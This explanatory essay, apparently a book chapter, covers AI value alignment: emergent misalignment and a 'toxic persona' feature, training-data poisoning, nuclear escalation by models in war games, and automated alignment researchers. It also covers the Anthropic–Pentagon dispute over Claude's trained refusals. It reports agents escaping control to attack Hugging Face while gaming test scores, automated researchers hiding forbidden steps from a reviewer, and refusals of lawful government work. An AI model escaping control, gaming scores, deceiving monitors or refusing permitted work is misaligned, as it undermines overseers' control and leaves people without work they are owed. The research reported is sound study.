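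A small calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model answers as a careful assistant 99% of the time and as a malicious character 1% of the time. The assistant writes insecure code in 10% of its answers and the malicious character in 80%. Every insecure answer is then eight times as likely to come from the malicious character. After three such answers in a row, the odds on the malicious character have gone from 1:99 to

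1 × 8³ : 99 = 512 : 99

which is a probability of about 84%. Training does not literally do this sum. The examples would also fit a third character, a well-meaning assistant who knows nothing about security, and a model that settled on that one would write bad code without wanting to enslave anybody. The explanation does not fully account for why training so often fails to settle there.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a second program to break these down into 2.1 million features, many of which respond to something people can recognise. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and looked for the ones that affected the model's behaviour.

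The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models made them less misaligned. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed as a result. Some of the models trained with rewards also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

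Several other features, mostly related to sarcasm, also had an effect, and different training data activated different mixtures of them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is uneven across questions. They could use the model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers afterward, which fits the idea that the training brings out something already in the model.

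The toxic persona feature may also help with verification. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, and saw misaligned answers once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. But the feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the model still got a perfect score on their behavioural test. Designers who can look inside a model may therefore catch a change before it affects the model's answers. They would have to know what to look for, though, as Wang and colleagues did because they had caused the problem themselves.

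### How easily further training reverses the change

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model again, this time on secure code. The misalignment practically disappeared after only about 120 examples, 2% of the number that had caused it. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

After the repair, some kinds of misbehaviour did not quite return to their original level, and the model corrected with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The health advice had mostly suppressed the malicious behaviour without undoing the coding habit the first fine-tuning was meant to teach. Wang and colleagues also warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

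Rao and colleagues give another reason for caution. They fine-tuned a medium-sized open model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to be enough to correct the model's misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model became misaligned a second time, so some of the apparent change in values may have been a change in style.

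This finding comes from one model, so it does not overturn the OpenAI result. But it shows that a tester can mistake a superficial change for a moral one. It also suggests that a repaired model is still vulnerable if an adversary trains it next.

Preventing misalignment may be easier than repairing it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned their new task before they became misaligned. Stopping the fine-tuning early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. This helps careful developers, but it doesn't prevent someone from deliberately training a malicious model.

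An enemy may be able to change a model's behaviour without capturing it. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 tampered training documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of several sizes.

Vanderelst and Winfield made their helpful robot aggressive by changing one line of code, and they knew exactly what the line did. Betley and colleagues changed far more of their model's behavior than they intended, because fine-tuning offers no comparable way to change one behavior in isolation. An army might fine-tune a model to write deceptive radio messages, for example, and find that it had also become less honest with the army's own officers. This is a guess, since none of these experiments used military data, but the army would be unwise to rule it out without testing.

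Sara Hooker, who leads a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that nothing stops people from undoing much of a model's alignment if they can keep training it after release. A developer can repair a model with 120 examples, but its next owner can undo that repair just as easily.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

A model's values can also appear to shift without retraining. Some evidence comes from simulated wars, which resemble the war games that worried Wiener.

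*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which the same language model ran eight countries that dealt with one another in turns. The researchers compared five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that several tended to escalate. They thought armies were more likely to use such models as advisers than to let them act alone, but warned that busy officials might come to follow the advice with so little thought that the model was in effect making the decisions.

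Those models are now long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three more recent ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power in six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

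The models chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000, which the models did not see. The table shows how often each model reached at least a given level during a game.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
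| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it usually stayed well below nuclear use and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Its median highest escalation level rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have judged the model restrained, perhaps too restrained to be useful as a military adviser.

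GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action. Payne had built in random accidents that sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one, and these raised the model's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000, the level for all-out nuclear war. In the first case, it had described its strikes as strictly limited to military targets. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made the model reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline can overcome this reluctance but not completely remove it. He admits that nobody outside the company can prove this.

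Each model made only 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself, so Gemini's 7% is a single game. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war, but 14 appearances are too few to rule out a rate of almost one in five. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. Payne expected newer versions to replace all three models soon, and those versions may behave differently.

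It is also unclear how much role-play tells us about a model's values. Payne told the models that one leader was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. A model that played such a leader recklessly may have been doing what he asked. No human players faced the same scenarios, so the results do not show that the models were more reckless than people would have been in the same game. (Payne does cite an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.)

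The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, a big enough lead won the game, and nobody on either side could die. Wiener had the same objection to war games.

Even so, the games are useful evidence about verification. Whatever the models' deeper values are, changing how the problem was framed moved one model from near-passivity to nuclear strikes. Real crises have deadlines, and an officer who asks a model for advice also gives it a role, a goal and a description of the enemy. If the advice depends that much on how the situation is described, testers need to vary the description, and an adversary who can influence the description can influence the advice.

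Something similar to Wiener's worry about scores has happened outside a game. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, called the attack an offshoot of the agents' efforts to cheat.

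### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The best evidence that designers can correct a model's values comes from an experiment that used AI systems to make the corrections. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems to reduce in smaller models. The problems included deception, flattery of the user's opinions, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), power seeking, and exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wanted.

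Five automated researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the result. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new training had closed:

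closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of a method that improves some results but not others. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is about 40%, but the geometric mean is about 15%. The researchers also excluded any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

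The automated researchers made progress on all ten problems. For each one, their leading method also improved the model's score on a test they had not been told about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and for almost all the problems they reduced bad behaviour in longer, open-ended conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The automated researchers could also submit about 150 methods and keep the best, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

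The complete system also reduced flattery, but most of the problem remained. It closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs that Chen and colleagues used to compare versions of the system. They did not test whether these gains survive long training on other tasks.

In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a few thousand well-chosen examples can produce much of the improvement that comes from a long training process, at least for these ten problems. But Sonnet 5 chose the examples using the same kind of audit that produced the 65% score, so the score is probably somewhat too high.

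Chen and colleagues also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these were reruns of an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but in a few cases the automated researcher tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of these became a reported method. The reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

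The larger limit is that all ten problems came with tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, so automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that nobody notices. A military model would face many questions that are hard to check. Researchers can count how often a model flatters its user, but they have no agreed test for whether it recommends attacks that would kill too many civilians. People would have to decide what "too many" means before an automated researcher could improve the model's score on such a test.

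### How much control designers have

None of this refutes the tool view as a claim about what machines are. Johnson's answer about the learning worm still applies, since people programmed how the insecure-code model learned and chose the data it learned from. If the persona explanation is right, its malicious behavior also came from people, through the villains they wrote.

But the experiments make it harder to say whose purposes such a machine carries out. Thousands of strangers wrote the training text, hired raters judged the model's answers, a company wrote the principles, and a customer may have fine-tuned the result. Betley and colleagues wanted a model that wrote insecure code, but theirs also recommended poisoning a husband. Calling such a model an extension of its designers leaves out most of the people who shaped it and suggests an intention that none of them had.

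Bryson claims that people determine a robot's goals by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. For language models, this is true only in a loose sense. Designers can push a model's values in a chosen direction. The repair of GPT-4o and the improvements that Chen and colleagues achieved are evidence that training can give machines values.

Designers cannot yet change one of a model's values and be sure that the others have stayed the same, or tell from a set of good answers that the model will behave the same way under a deadline. This is a minor problem if the model drafts emails that someone reads before sending, but a serious one if an army wants it to help choose targets, because a general tendency to behave well is a poor substitute for a rule about whom it may kill. Developers who know this may prefer to restrict how customers use a model instead of relying on its training alone,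 as Anthropic has done with Claude's military use.

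## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: a dispute over whose values a military model carries

Anthropic trains Claude towards the values the company wants it to have and limits what customers may do with it. In early 2026 the Pentagon refused to accept two of those limits. The two sides disagreed about whose purposes a military model should serve when the company that built it and the military that uses it want different things, though neither claimed that Claude had purposes of its own.

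The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, on facts that neither side seriously disputes.

### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, in March 2025, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those two limits were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret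 clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, traded drafts for three months.

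On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin points out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential.

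Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, so the company sued twice on 9 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). It challenged the first designation before Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the second in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because that law lets an excluded supplier go straight there, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

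### Terms in a contract and tendencies in a model

Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model, it runs separate software that watches for harmful requests and can sometimes intervene, and it makes customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, that software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, so Anthropic can limit that version only through training and the contract.

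The two disputed limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so if officers had broken the contract by connecting Claude to an armed drone, the company might never have found out.

A trained restriction, by contrast, stays in the model whatever the contract allows, and the user may discover it only when the model refuses. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. She does not say in her order whether the training or the monitoring software caused the refusals, and the agency's staff probably could not have told which it was.

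Signing the Pentagon's clause would therefore have removed the two contractual limits and left Claude's trained tendencies as they were. The government's lawyers made a similar point in court, writing that they were concerned Anthropic might secretly alter the model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", regardless of the department's contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation just by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

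### Anthropic's two objections

Amodei told the Pentagon that he objected to Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because it was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. In his public statement he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

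The experiments on language models give him some support. In Payne's simulated crises, a deadline was enough to make a previously restrained model use nuclear weapons in every game. But that was a different company's model playing a role, and the court record contains no test of Claude in a weapon. Lin accepted that Anthropic believed Claude was not ready, but she did not have to decide whether Anthropic was right.

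An argument from reliability would also no longer hold if a later model passed realistic tests. It also does not explain why the supplier should forbid the use instead of just warning against it. The maker of a crane states the maximum load, and a buyer who exceeds it takes the risk. Anthropic gave a moral reason as well, saying that giving up these limits would contradict the purpose for which its founders created the company. That is a good reason for Anthropic to turn down the work, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

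The surveillance objection, by contrast, becomes stronger as models become more capable. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an analyst might lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's and combine them with other records. Nobody who wrote the rules had imagined that one office could do this.

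### The Pentagon's need to know what the model will do

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael gave the charge some support, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Such a call would be unworkable in missile defence, where the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. His account of the meeting comes from his declaration, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

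His four-page memo of 2 March was the government's whole written case for the designation. In it he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained about the company's statements to the press and about an executive who had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei had already confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use.

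Underneath the complaints lies a reasonable demand, which is that commanders must know the model will perform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly refuses 1 lawful request in 1,000 and that a headquarters sends it 500 requests during an operation. If refusals are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

A model that refuses to summarise a document wastes a few minutes, but people could die if it refuses to check whether a vehicle is friendly. The commander faces that risk whether the refusal comes from the company's ethics or from a defect. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

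There is also a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Hegseth said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. Anthropic largely agreed about who should command, but denied that selling a product obliges the seller to support every lawful use of it.

### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth had set out what he wanted from AI models before the dispute became public, in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). The strategy bars the Pentagon from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and requires it to use models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

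Objectivity is a sensible test for factual questions, such as how many tanks are in a photograph. A model that changed the count to suit its developer's politics would be dangerous. But a model that recommends targets must also weigh destroying the tanks against the lives of the family next door, and that judgment has no factually right answer. If the developer does not deliberately set the weight, the training text and the raters' preferences will set it by accident, and the model will still have values, though nobody chose them.

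Because a refusal is not a false statement, a model that declined to pick targets could score perfectly on truthfulness and still be useless to the officer who asked.

The strategy puts speed ahead of this kind of checking. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, told officials to remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Yet Michael warned in March that each new model from Anthropic might conceal something. To rule out a refusal rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 requests without a refusal. A computer can send those in an afternoon, but finding 3,000 requests that resemble what officers will ask in a real operation takes much longer, and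 a 30-day schedule is likely to cut that work short.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law against covert attacks, so it would not cover a company that openly insists on a contract term.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed Claude model does not change and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it have tested it. The government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers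 could do the same, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, which she concluded came from the company's public criticism. She therefore ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had skipped legally required steps, such as telling Congress which milder measures he had considered.

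According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national-security system. That position is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because an official who expected Anthropic to poison its model would be unlikely to want the model writing that software.

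The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

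Katsas relied on Anthropic's own admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent actions the company doesn't want the model to take. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that this law concerns what Anthropic does, not why. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

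| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes, the law concerns an adversary's sabotage | No |
| Main fact about Claude | Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, and the Pentagon tests each new one | Anthropic builds restrictions into the model |
| Retaliation | Proved | Rejected |
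| Effect | Strikes down this designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. That makes sense for the two statutes, which set different tests, but it can hardly cover retaliation, on which the two courts disagreed. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has Henderson arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a risk. This would be an odd reason to dissent, and the summary has almost certainly dropped a "not".)

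The courts mostly considered the technology at different stages. Lin's firmest findings are that Anthropic can do nothing once Claude is delivered. Katsas was worried about what the company trains into Claude before delivery, which those findings do not address. But his worry applies to any supplier that trains its model to refuse anything, including whoever replaces Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google.

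On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and in mid-November the Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing. The government had also appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Whether the Pentagon's tests would find a planted value

Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a vulnerability. That was enough in court, because a party cannot win a factual point without evidence, but it does not settle whether the tests would miss one. The tests use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare Claude's answers with earlier results and with people's answers. They could easily miss a behaviour planted through tampered training documents if only a rare phrase triggers it.

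So the government had a better argument than the one it made, but even that argument gives no reason to single out Anthropic. A careless supplier, or a foreign agent on a supplier's staff, could also introduce a hidden behaviour. Anthropic had named the two uses it objected to, which at least told testers where to look. A critic of the designation writing in Lawfare takes a similar position. The critic grants that Claude raises real questions about the vendor's reliability but argues that the designation went beyond the law.

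### If the model keeps its designer's values

The more faithfully Claude carries out Anthropic's intentions, the less useful it may be as a tool for a customer who does not share them.

One answer is that the designer's values should prevail, since the designer knows best where the model fails. But those values are hard to specify. Suppose Claude ranks ten targets and an officer approves the whole list in 20 seconds. Under a contract, lawyers can argue about whether that is autonomous warfare, but a trained model would have to recognise it from the request. A request for the coordinates of every truck in a photograph looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or straight to a missile. A model that always refused such requests would be useless for the intelligence work Anthropic permits, and if it refused only when someone mentioned the missile, users could easily fool it by leaving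 that out.

Verification would require Anthropic to see how the military uses Claude, which it cannot do now, and the Pentagon to confirm that Claude has no restrictions beyond the ones it knows about. Anthropic could address much of the Pentagon's reasonable concern by providing a full list of the refusals it has trained into the model, with test cases for each.

Even then, a value built into a model has an effect only while the customer keeps using that model. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Once the Pentagon switched to those vendors, Anthropic's limits did not protect anyone from what their models might do.

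### If the model takes on its user's values

The Pentagon's answer fits the ordinary idea of a tool and makes responsibility clearer, since the people who give the orders also answer for them. But "the user" of a military model may be an operator, a commander, the Secretary or the president. DARPA's triage researchers avoided this problem by choosing one decision-maker or a small group for the system to match. An army would have to specify whose instructions prevail when they conflict, and what the model does when the highest-ranking person's instruction is unlawful.

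Soldiers are supposed to refuse an order to shoot prisoners, and that check disappears wherever a model that never refuses takes over their work. Amodei had argued in a January essay for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies. The case for some limit on the orders a military model will follow is strong, whoever sets it.

The Pentagon is well placed to test a model for obedience because it knows its own missions and controls the data, but making the model obedient may take further training. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, training a model to stop refusing had milder side effects than training it on insecure code, but an army would still have to test the model well outside the intended task.

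### If the model follows the law

Letting the law decide does not resolve the dispute, even though neither side defends breaking the law. An "all lawful uses" clause does not build the law into the model. In practice, it gives the model its user's values, because the user decides what is lawful during an operation and a court may disagree only months later.

Training a model to apply the law for itself runs into the same problem as Arkin's formulas, whose terms require a judgement before a machine can apply them. In this dispute, for example, federal judges had full briefing and months to think, yet reached opposite conclusions on whether the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. A model asked whether a strike is lawful would have far less information and perhaps a minute to decide.

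The law also permits much of what Anthropic fears. Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for autonomous weapons without banning them, so a lawful weapon could still depend on a model that its maker thinks is not ready. Anthropic complains that the law on surveillance has not caught up. Only a legislature can fill that gap. Unlike Anthropic's contract, a statute would bind every supplier and still apply if the Pentagon changed contractors. Somebody outside the Pentagon would have to check compliance, because the supplier cannot see how the military uses the model and the military would otherwise be judging itself.

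A narrower version is feasible. Lawyers disagree about who counts as taking part in hostilities, but they agree that an army may not massacre its prisoners. Developers could publish a list of such clear crimes and train a model to refuse to plan them. They could also let the Pentagon measure how often the model wrongly refuses similar but lawful requests, such as one for moving prisoners away from the fighting. People would still decide the hard cases, and a Pentagon that asks only for lawful uses would have little reason to object.
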